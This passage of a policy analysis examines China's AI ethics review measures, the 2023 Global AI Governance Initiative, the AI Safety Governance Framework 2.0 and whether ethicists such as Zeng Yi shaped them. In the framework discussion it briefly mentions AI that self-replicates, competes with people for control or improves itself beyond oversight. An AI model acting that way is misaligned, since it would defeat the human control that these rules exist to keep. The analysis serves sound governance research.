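The science ministry set out the details in its *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which took effect on 1 December 2023. Nine other bodies signed them, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the science committee of the Central Military Commission. A review committee must have at least seven members, including scientists from the relevant field, people with a background in ethics or law, and somebody from outside the organisation. Two-thirds of the members present must approve a decision. Researchers who forge documents, start without approval or go beyond what the committee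 approved can face penalties under existing laws.

For some research, the organisation's own committee isn't enough. The ministry published a list of seven activities that also need approval from a panel of outside experts. Four are biological or medical, such as putting human stem cells into animal embryos and letting them develop. The other three are about computing:

- systems that merge people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
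- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks.

"Highly autonomous" AI was on a compulsory list by the end of 2023, well before the government had any ethics review rules specifically for AI.

### Eleven signatories, then ten

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released a draft of those rules for public comment in August 2025, titled *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025). According to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)*, the ministry and its partners adopted the final version on 20 March 2026. They published it at the start of April.

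Ten bodies signed the final text. That is the number in Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) and in the industry ministry's own explanation of 10 April, and SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* names all ten:

1. Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
2. National Development and Reform Commission
3. Ministry of Education
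4. Ministry of Science and Technology
5. Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs
6. National Health Commission
7. People's Bank of China
8. Cyberspace Administration of China
9. Chinese Academy of Sciences
10. China Association for Science and Technology

The final text has ten signatories, and a count of eleven probably comes from the draft. The culture and tourism ministry and the financial regulator signed only the draft, while the education ministry signed only the final text. The 2023 measures also had ten signatories, but the list was different.

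The internet regulator was listed second on the draft and eighth on the final text. The change probably means little, because the names after the industry ministry on the final list seem to follow the State Council's usual order of precedence. Singer and Sheehan's rule of thumb about signatures would otherwise suggest that the regulator had lost a lot of ground.

Unlike the voluntary 2021 norms, the measures are binding, though Xinhua calls them a "trial guideline". Most of the provisions on review are duties, and Article 32 provides for penalties under four named laws, on cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and scientific and technological progress. The draft had named only the last of these. SESEC points out that the measures have no penalties of their own, so any penalty for a company that skips a review depends on those other laws.

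### Who has to set up a committee

Article 9 of the final measures requires ethics committees "in accordance with" Article 4 of the 2023 measures, which makes them compulsory only for organisations that work in fields such as AI and whose research touches on ethically sensitive areas. Other organisations may set up a committee if their circumstances call for one. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes a full translation of the final measures, therefore overstates the requirement when it reports that every university, research institute and company developing AI must establish a committee.

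The wording of this duty has varied. CSET's English translation of the 2022 opinions uses "or" where the 2023 measures use "and". The "or" would cover far more organisations, but it may have come from the translators rather than the government. The August 2025 draft softened the duty by requiring a committee only from organisations "with the necessary prerequisites", which a small firm could have argued it lacked. The final text dropped that phrase and returned to the 2023 rule.

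Even in an organisation without an ethics committee, the leader of a project that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development must apply for a review. Local authorities and ministries may set up "service centres" that review projects for clients, including people with no employer. The final measures forbid a centre from carrying out both the initial review and the expert review of the same project, a safeguard missing from the draft.

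Geopolitechs compares the system to the regulation of medicines because reviewers keep monitoring a project after approving it. The comparison slightly overstates the reviewers' independence, since an outside regulator decides whether a drug may go on sale, while most AI projects in China will go before a committee that the developer appoints and pays for. The new committees have a stronger basis than a voluntary one like Megvii's, because the law requires them, they include some outside members, and they must register on a national platform and report every year. Their independence will depend on whether they can refuse a project that the developer badly wants.

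### What the reviewers check

Article 15 has six points for reviewers to consider. Most have a close relative in the 2021 norms.

| Point | What reviewers ask in 2026 | Nearest articles of the 2021 norms |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Does the project have scientific and social value, and do its benefits justify its risks? | 3(1) |
| Fairness | Are the training data and design reasonable, and is there protection against bias and "algorithmic exploitation"? | 3(2), 13 |
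| Control and trust | Can the system cope with extreme conditions? Can users control, guide and intervene in its basic operation? Are there monitoring and emergency plans? | 3(4), 12, 17 |
| Transparency | Does the developer reasonably disclose the system's purpose, logic and potential risks? | 12, 16 |
| Accountability | Do logs make every stage traceable, and are the staff qualified? | 3(5) |
| Privacy | Does the developer protect private data well enough, from collection to use? | 3(3) |

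Five of the six points match basic requirements in the 2021 norms. The sixth, transparency, replaces the norms' requirement to improve people's knowledge of AI ethics. A reviewer can't easily check that requirement in a project plan, and the 2026 measures cover it in separate articles on education and publicity. The draft had no heading for well-being or privacy, so the text moved closer to the committee's list between August and April. But these topics are common in AI ethics everywhere, and the 2026 measures don't list the norms among their stated bases, which are the law on scientific and technological progress, the 2022 opinions and the 2023 measures.

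The reviewers' questions are easier to answer than the norms were to follow. For example, the norm "take responsibility" becomes a question about logs. "Algorithmic exploitation" is new, and Geopolitechs connects it with delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers whose work software manages.

The control requirement also became easier to check, but narrower. The governance committee wrote only of "humans", while the 2026 measures specify users, and a reviewer can test whether users can intervene. But the measures no longer require AI to "always" stay under control, and they omit the explicit right to stop a system. Users could also have all the controls they need while the developer no longer knows what the system is doing.

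Another change from the draft matters more for dangerous AI. The industry ministry's draft would have required applicants to assess the risks of the "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of their technology, while the final version requires them to assess the risks of its expected application. A company that builds a model for designing drugs therefore has to consider what could go wrong when chemists use it for that purpose, but the application rules do not clearly require it to consider someone using the model to design a poison. A committee could still ask about such misuse, because it has to weigh a project's risks against its benefits.

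### The second review

The 2026 list of activities that need an expert panel has three entries, almost identical to the three computing entries from 2023. The ministries added nothing in two and a half years of rapid progress, although they may change the list at any time. SESEC compares the list to the high-risk categories in the European Union's AI Act, but notes that it only triggers the extra review and isn't a full classification of AI systems.

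The imagined company in Hefei, whose AI system runs a robot laboratory to find battery materials, would probably need both reviews. The project leader would first give the company's committee a plan covering the algorithms, data, testing methods and expected uses, along with a risk assessment and an emergency plan. At least five members would have to attend the meeting, a quorum that SESEC wrongly gives as the size of the committee. The committee would normally have 30 days to approve the project, refuse it or send it back. The Chinese term for the last option, 修改后再审, means another review after the changes, though Geopolitechs translates it as "approval after modification".

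Because the system makes its own decisions and handles chemicals that can explode, it should count as a highly autonomous system in a setting with safety risks. The company would then apply to the provincial authorities for an expert panel. Under the 2023 rules, which still apply here, the panel needs at least five experts, none from the company's committee, and two-thirds must agree. After approval, the company's committee would check on the project about every six months instead of every twelve.

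The system in Hefei also rewrites parts of its own planning software. Project leaders must promptly report changes in ethical risk, and the project must repeat both reviews if the change is major. This requirement suits a self-modifying system better than anything in the 2021 norms, though it relies on the project leader noticing the change.

The company's planned successor, which would design new AI systems, is harder to classify. It would be highly autonomous, but the list covers such systems only in settings with risks to health or *anquan*, which means both safety and security. If the successor ran entirely in a data centre and never handled chemicals, an official who took *anquan* to mean safety at work would leave it off the list, but one who took it to include the security of networks or of the country would put it on. If it were left off, only the company's own committee would examine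 it, and none of the six points covers how capable the system might become.

Article 26 exempts a project from the expert panel's review if it already goes through registration, filing or approval under the rules on deepfakes, recommendation algorithms or generative AI, and that process covers ethics. The industry ministry says this reduces the burden on companies. China's most capable chatbots are generative AI services, so they may be among the systems that most often avoid this second review. The exemption leaves less of a gap if the internet regulator examines the same risks, but its rules have mainly covered content.

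This puts the 2026 measures at step (b) at most. Applicants must assess "potential" ethical risks, but the list's entry on autonomy is about present technology, since a driverless shuttle bus is autonomous enough to qualify. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), a May report on the industry ministry's plan to try out the reviews, also emphasises present technology. The risks it names are algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence. The pilot starts in provinces that already have national pilot zones for applying AI in industry. These provinces are supposed to refine their own rules, help organisations set up committees, try out service centres and turn what they learn into technical standards.

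### The 2023 initiative

Chinese diplomats had meanwhile taken up the question of human control. In October 2023 the foreign ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative, a non-binding statement of what China wants from other countries and from itself. Much of it is about sovereignty, equal access to AI and opposition to technological blockades, an implicit reply to American export controls.

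The initiative repeats several phrases from the governance committee's texts and combines the committee's goals from 2019 and 2021. It calls for AI always to develop in a way that benefits human civilisation, and for research and development bodies to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The second request is more specific than the 2021 version, which applied to everyone. The initiative also repeats the committee's calls for agile governance and for AI that people can review, monitor and trace.

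In its initiative, the foreign ministry warned of "unpredictable risks" from AI and called for a system of testing based on levels of risk. It didn't mention general AI, superintelligence or more advanced systems, so the initiative is at step (b), one step below the 2019 principles. The initiative doesn't name its drafters. Zeng had spoken about extinction at the UN Security Council three months earlier, but the initiative includes none of that language.

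The initiative had some effect in China. According to Geopolitechs, the industry ministry listed implementing it among the aims of the August 2025 draft measures on ethics review. This aim fits the initiative's request that countries build ethics review systems, but neither version of the measures includes the initiative's sentence on permanent human control.

### Loss of control, in so many words

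The clearest official language on advanced AI is in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released on 15 September 2025. The cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) and the national computer emergency response centre, both under the internet regulator, issued it. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe it as non-binding guidance that may lead to standards and regulation.

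The framework's appendix on trustworthy AI begins with loss of control and calls for a system of human control at critical stages, so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". Elsewhere, the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that it also covers AI that becomes aware of itself, copies itself and competes with people for control, which is step (d), the top of the scale.

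The first version of the framework, from September 2024, had already included self-aware AI beyond human control as an extreme scenario, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Chinese technical guidance therefore reached step (d) a year earlier than the second version alone would suggest. In 2025, Sheehan and Singer found a deeper discussion in the second version, with countermeasures attached to the risks. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote an official explainer, considered the attention to extreme and existential risks one of the most important changes.

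The framework uses "loss of control" in two senses. In one passage it refers to knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons getting into the wrong hands through AI, and the proposed remedy is to keep sensitive material out of the training data. This danger comes from people misusing AI, and it would exist even if the AI did exactly as its users asked. The passages about human decision-making and circuit breakers are about losing control of AI itself.

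The framework also gives a rough way to tell which AI is "more advanced", which the 2019 principles lacked. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that it sorts risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on how intelligent the system is, where people use it and on what scale. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading risks. After the first framework, TC260 had a draft plan for technical standards within four months, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content were in force within another nine.

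Sheehan and Singer think the framework's main audience is domestic. It was released during China's own cybersecurity week, not at the UN meetings a week later, and its first version led to Chinese standards. Standards-writers are already using it, so it seems to be more than diplomacy, even if nobody yet has to install a circuit breaker. How seriously to take its warnings is still open to argument. Sceptics can say the framework is partly for show, since it came with an official English translation and its first version was meant to support the 2023 initiative. Loss of control is also only one of nearly thirty risks in it, and Sheehan and Singer point out that control of political content has driven China's binding rules so far.

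It is less clear why the ethics measures of April 2026 have nothing similar. The final text came out a year and a half after the first framework and half a year after the second, and the internet regulator both guided the framework and signed the measures, so neither timing nor ignorance can explain the omission. The most likely explanation is a division of labour. An ethics committee at a hospital or a delivery company can check logs and privacy but would not know how to assess whether a model might seek power, and TC260 and the testing laboratories are better placed to do that. If so, the most serious risks will not be addressed until there are technical standards for them, and most technical standards in China are voluntary.

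The framework's acknowledgements include leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. Sheehan and Singer don't mention any member of the governance committee in connection with the framework, so it is unclear from their account whether Xue Lan, Zeng or their institutions contributed.

### The committee and its members now

The governance committee has left little public trace since 2021. No later committee document or revision of the norms has come to light. The committee appears mostly in its members' titles, as in Zeng's articles of 2022 and the later biographies of Zeng and Xue. It may still give advice in private, but the new review system gives it no role. Organisations' own committees do the first review, provinces and ministries convene the expert panels, and the industry and science ministries list the activities that need expert review. Under Article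 29 of the 2026 measures, the industry ministry leads on AI ethics, while the science ministry, which houses the governance committee, coordinates science ethics in general.

Its two best-known members, Xue and Zeng, have become more prominent and more outspoken about advanced AI. On 30 April 2026 both spoke about existential risk at the US Capitol, where Xue described the 2019 principles as the first layer of Chinese AI governance. This is fair as history, since the principles came before any of China's binding rules on AI. It is less accurate if "layer" implies a legal basis for later rules, because the ethics measures published a few weeks before the Capitol event are based on a law, the 2022 opinions and the 2023 measures.

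In a July interview with People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, Xue divided the risks of AI into misuse, loss of control and disruption of society. He said the first two had already begun to appear and called loss of control the most concerning. In 2019, when the principles came out, he had talked about privacy and deepfakes. The introduction to Pekingnology's translation of the interview lists his posts at Tsinghua University, but neither it nor Xue mentioned his position as chair of the governance committee.

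The interviewer suggested that if AI is humanity's partner, as people now often say, it might count as an agent in its own right. Xue replied that humanity must keep "ultimate control" over AI systems. He mentioned that a growing number of people in the industry are asking whether it is time to pause. Asked if a pause could work, he didn't answer directly. He described a stage at which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers and nobody can know how capable it will become, and said that this stage "must be avoided".

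## What can be shown about the ethicists' influence

It is easy to move from the fact that Zeng Yi sat on the governance committee to the idea that he shaped Chinese AI policy. That idea combines four claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before:

- Zeng sat on the committee. A list of members is enough to show this.
- He helped write its documents. This takes drafts, minutes or testimony from somebody who was present, preferably somebody other than Zeng.
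- The wording is different because of him. This takes a phrase that leads back to him, and a reason to think it wouldn't have been there anyway.
- The wording changed what officials or companies did. This takes a later rule or decision that borrowed from the documents, and a reason to think it would otherwise have turned out differently.

### Membership and drafting

Nobody disputes the membership, and Yang names Zeng among those at the first meeting.

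He very probably also helped write the 2019 principles, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, the list of posts on his project's website, lists him only as a member. His centre and the Carnegie Council both credit him with more than membership, but people often supply their own biographies, so these may not be independent sources.

The best outside source is MERICS, which credited Zeng with a leading role in drafting "several seminal documents", though its endnote leads to Zeng's own project websites. It called only three texts "seminal": the Beijing AI Principles, the 2019 national principles and an industry pledge. The "several" therefore probably include the national principles, unless MERICS was also counting lesser documents, such as the Beijing principles on AI for children on its timeline. MERICS published its report in June 2021, three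 months before the ethical norms came out, so it can't support any claim about them. There is little evidence of Zeng's part in the 2021 norms beyond his centre's own statement.

MERICS accepted that Zeng helped write important texts but left open whether his work changed anything. It thought that academics seemed to be gaining influence over official AI governance, citing Zeng and Xue Lan's seats on the committee. But it said it "remains to be seen" how far scholars could directly push government policy, company practice and regulation towards higher ethical standards.

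### Tracing a phrase to its source

Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, has shown that outsiders can change Chinese AI rules. Using a method he calls reverse engineering, he breaks a finished regulation into its terms and requirements and traces each one back to its source. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) gives two examples that set a useful standard for judging Zeng's case.

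In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery companies' algorithms pushed food-delivery riders to run red lights and ride against traffic. The article, which drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists, went viral. In August 2021 the internet regulator published draft rules on recommendation algorithms that required companies to protect workers whose schedules and pay are set by algorithms. The rules were mainly about online content, and the regulator had no obvious interest in riders' hours. Advisers who worked on the rules told Sheehan that the article and the outcry over it were the reason for the provision.

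In December 2020 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for rules on "deepfakes" (深度伪造). Seven months earlier the technology company Tencent had called this word unscientific in a report and proposed "deep synthesis" (深度合成) instead. The regulator's draft rules, published in January 2022, used Tencent's term.

(One of the sociologists behind the *Renwu* article, Sun Ping, appears in this paper as a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which would make the riders' provision the academy's best claim to influence. Sheehan's earlier paper places Sun at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a separate institution, and that is correct.)

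The riders' case is convincing because the idea was public beforehand, the drafters had no reason of their own to include it, and people involved confirmed the connection. The evidence for the sentence on future AI in the 2019 principles is fairly strong on the first two points, since the Beijing text was already public and such principles rarely covered the subject, but no drafter has said where the sentence came from.

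Most reports on the 2019 principles left out the sentence, but Technology Times, a Pakistani news outlet, paraphrased Zeng as saying that the principles addressed AI's long-term development and proposed forecasting research, so that future AI would benefit "humanity, society and ecology". No other committee member seems to have mentioned the sentence to reporters at the time. Zeng's list of beneficiaries is also closer to the Beijing text, which has society and nature, than to the national one, which has only humanity. He was apparently explaining the committee's sentence with his own earlier one in mind. This makes it more likely that he sponsored the committee's sentence, though he may only have been the member who cared about it most.

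The same test gives a much weaker result for the 2021 requirement that AI always stay under human control. Control is a common subject in Chinese AI documents, so a drafter could have thought of it without an ethicist. In Yang's comparison of Chinese, European and American texts, controllability tied with security and privacy as the most common label in the Chinese texts, but wasn't among the top three in the European or American ones. The future-risk clause, the wording most plausibly Zeng's, was left out of the 2021 norms while he was still on the committee, so either he couldn't keep it or he didn't try.

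### A community that the government leads

Qiao-Franco and Zhu (2022), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice*, treat the people who make AI ethics policy as a "community of practice", a group whose members learn from one another by working on shared problems. They study how interactions among members change what China treats as an ethical risk, and find a fairly stable group of officials, academics and companies that the government actively builds and leads. Looking for one person's phrase may therefore be the wrong way to study Chinese policymaking.

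*Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (Jiang, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, summarises the study's account of who has power in this group. The government can influence who joins, especially in large national technology programmes. Academics advise through official procedures and informal contacts but have no say in the final decision. Companies increasingly set technical standards, and the public is absent. Academics and companies take part anyway because they get government resources and support and face common problems, including competition from the West.

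This approach describes Zeng's position well, because his posts in government, research and industry bodies meant he kept meeting many of the same people. But it is not much help in deciding who influenced whom. If Zeng and an official at the science ministry worked together for two years and ended up using the same words, the official may have learned from Zeng, or Zeng may have learned what the official would accept.

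The account of academics as advisers without a vote also needs some qualification. Sheehan writes in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that senior Chinese scientists and academics often have a stronger voice in policy than their American counterparts, because technology executives dominate the American debate. In his paper on the roots of the regulations, he describes the internet regulator consulting more than a hundred experts on a single rule. Some only comment, while others "take the pen" and write parts of it. An adviser without a final vote can still have considerable influence by writing the first draft, because officials then need a reason to change it.

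The binding rules came from other agencies' networks, which weakens the case for Zeng's influence. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) names four scholars as particularly notable in China's AI governance debates: Zhang Linghan, Sun Ping, Liang Zheng and Xue. Zeng isn't among them. Sheehan was mainly interested in the rules on algorithms and chatbots, so the omission is weak evidence of how much Zeng influenced ethics documents. But the science ministry signed neither the rules on recommendation algorithms nor those on deepfakes, so an adviser to that ministry was somewhat removed from the making of the binding rules.

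Zeng had a better chance of influencing the 2022 opinions on science ethics, because the science ministry wrote the first draft. He could have done so through the governance committee or the national ethics commission, but there is no evidence that he or the governance committee took part in drafting the opinions.

### Who gets credit for the turn to AI safety

Carnegie's later work gives the governance committee a small but definite place in the history of Chinese concern about advanced AI. Sheehan calls the 2021 norms the "first hint" that worries about the most advanced AI were entering policy discussion, because of their line on human control, but cautions that they didn't necessarily represent the leadership's views. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports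 and party documents. It traces the concern to a few scientists in the late 2010s, and also says that it first reached policy in a significant way with the 2021 norms.

Both accounts probably start the official history too late. The last sentence of the 2019 principles is more explicit about future AI than anything in the norms. Including it would support crediting the committee from an earlier date, but it would also contradict the idea that concern grew steadily, since the committee then dropped the sentence.

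The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in Paris in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues credit its creation mainly to individuals and to events abroad. In May 2023, Chinese academics signed an international statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. That November, China attended the British government's summit on advanced AI at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced their institutes. Prominent Chinese experts then wanted a Chinese institute, and several groups seem to have competed during 2024 to fill that role.

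The paper profiles four people who helped build the network: Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist; Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Xue; and Zeng. Yao and Fu never sat on the seven-member committee. The profile of Xue mentions the 2021 norms and identifies him as chair of the body that published them. The profile of Zeng mentions his seat on the committee, his work at the United Nations, his signature on the extinction statement and the safety institute he runs in Beijing, but not the norms.

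Zeng was close to the planning of the network. In a speech at the United Nations in September 2024, he showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". This is a nearly word-for-word translation of the Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) under which the network appeared five months later. He may have proposed the name or merely known of it. The network's address and telephone number, however, are at Tsinghua University, where Xue, Yao and Fu work.

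On this evidence the committee's documents were not very important to the network. Without them, Yao would still have given his warnings and Britain would still have held its summit at Bletchley, which seems to have mattered much more to the network. The committee may have mattered more as a place where people became familiar with the subject. By July 2024 Zhou Bowen, who had joined the committee from JD.com, was running the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory and arguing, with Yao, for an urgent shift of research towards safety. But there is no evidence that he got the idea from the committee.

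The network is a modest result because it represents China abroad and doesn't appear to test Chinese models. Singer and colleagues think the government probably backed it mostly to gain a place in international discussions.

### The case against influence

A sceptic would say that officials picked experts whose views already suited them and then kept only the language that cost nothing.

Much of this fits what is known. The government influences who belongs to the policy community, and Sheehan's 2023 paper describes a debate in which few people challenge the prevailing ideology and nobody considers proposals that contradict Xi Jinping's stated wishes. Zeng's "harmony" already fitted official vocabulary when he joined the committee, and that vocabulary already included the language of control. In a 2026 interview with ISDP, a Stockholm think tank, Tom Abram traces the Chinese interest in "controllable"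 AI to Xi's 2018 speech. Sheehan thinks senior leaders mostly used such phrases to mean national security and sovereign control over AI, so their repetition of them may have had little to do with machines escaping human control.

The sceptic's best evidence is that, from the Beijing text through the two national ones to the binding measures of 2026, the texts on ethics with more official force broadly contained less about future AI. The committee's promises also required little change when it made them. In 2021 no Chinese company had a system that people were likely to lose control of, so a duty to keep control didn't restrict anyone.

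Selection doesn't explain everything. An official who wanted only convenient views had no need to choose an adviser on a Cambridge project about the risks of general AI, or to include a sentence about those risks. Perhaps nobody at the ministry thought the subject important enough to object to. If so, an ethicist had some freedom because the stakes seemed low, and that would still be a minor form of influence.

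Cheap wording can also be an expert's choice. The finished sentence would look the same whether officials had weakened it or Zeng had.

*China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (Sheehan, 2022) warns that the tempting view of all Chinese AI governance as a "fig leaf" for surveillance misses regulatory changes with large consequences. The provision on delivery riders supports this. An engineering manager at a delivery company told Sheehan that changing the algorithm had become a top priority, although Sheehan doesn't claim that riders' lives improved much. So outsiders can get China to adopt rules that burden companies. But the riders' provision took rider deaths, a viral article and a regulator unusually sensitive to public anger, and the committee's ethicists had nothing comparable behind them. Tencent's success also shows that outside influence can make a rule sound milder.

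### The case for influence

The favourable case is that the committee's wording made losing control of AI a respectable subject, whether or not it restrained anybody in 2019 or 2021. A scholar who wanted to discuss the subject in 2023 could cite a document on the science ministry's own website, which was safer than citing an Oxford philosopher. Officials could repeat the phrase for the same reason.

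The main evidence is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi introduced in October 2023. Sheehan notes that its call for AI to remain always under human control echoes the 2021 norms, and he thinks this turned the phrase into a principle backed by the top leadership. The initiative shares several phrases with the committee's texts, which suggests that its drafters consulted them. The first AI Safety Governance Framework was meant to support the initiative, so the committee's wording may have reached the most explicit official warnings by that route.

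The evidence linking the committee to the initiative is fairly good, although the foreign ministry also uses the phrase "always under human control" about autonomous weapons and may have taken it from its own diplomats. The evidence linking the initiative to the framework's warnings is weaker, because only the framework mentions self-aware machines. That idea must have come from somewhere else, and by 2024 there were many possible sources. ChatGPT had appeared, and Yao was telling a conference in Shanghai that humans would be "eliminated" if they did nothing.

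Officials also had older texts to draw on. In a July 2024 decision, the party leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety, alongside measures on natural disasters, biological threats and other public dangers. An official explanation of the decision listed AI's risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. The State Council had named all of these in its 2017 plan, whereas the 2019 principles hardly touch on employment, so whoever wrote the explanation may well have gone back to the plan.

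The two cases can both be partly right, since wording that commits nobody to much when it is written can still be useful five years later. The sceptic is probably right about how officials chose the experts and how little the promises required. The committee's wording plausibly helped with the 2023 initiative, but the claim that it helped with anything binding is close to guesswork. Chinese scientists probably did influence policy on advanced AI after 2023, but the evidence is mostly about their public warnings and foreign contacts.

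### Evidence that would tell them apart

Drafts would be the most useful evidence. If an early version of the 2019 principles contained "superintelligence" and a later one didn't, that would mean someone had tried to go further and been stopped, and comments in the margins might show who. If the sentence on future AI first appeared in a version by ministry staff, Zeng would have little claim to it.

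Interviews are more realistic. Sheehan got drafting advisers to explain the riders' provision within a few years of its publication, so an interviewer could ask the people who wrote the 2023 initiative which documents they were working from. An interviewer could also ask who else the ministry considered for the committee in 2019. If it turned down candidates with more troublesome views, that would support the sceptic's case far better than the final list of members does.

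Some of the work can be done without access to officials. If the committee's wording made it legitimate to raise concerns later, Chinese articles about loss of control from 2022 and 2023 should cite it, particularly those in party newspapers and journals, where a safe precedent matters most. If they cite Xi and foreign scientists instead, the committee probably made little difference. Anyone with a database of Chinese articles could check this in a few weeks.

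The hardest test of influence is whether the wording leads to a decision that goes against someone's interests. An ethics committee might refuse a profitable project because people could not reliably control the system, or regulators might turn "always under human control" into a mandatory standard that delays a leading company's model. The sceptic would expect neither to happen unless officials wanted the result for other reasons. If either did happen, it would also matter whether the people responsible attributed the requirement to the committee's texts or to something written after ChatGPT's release.
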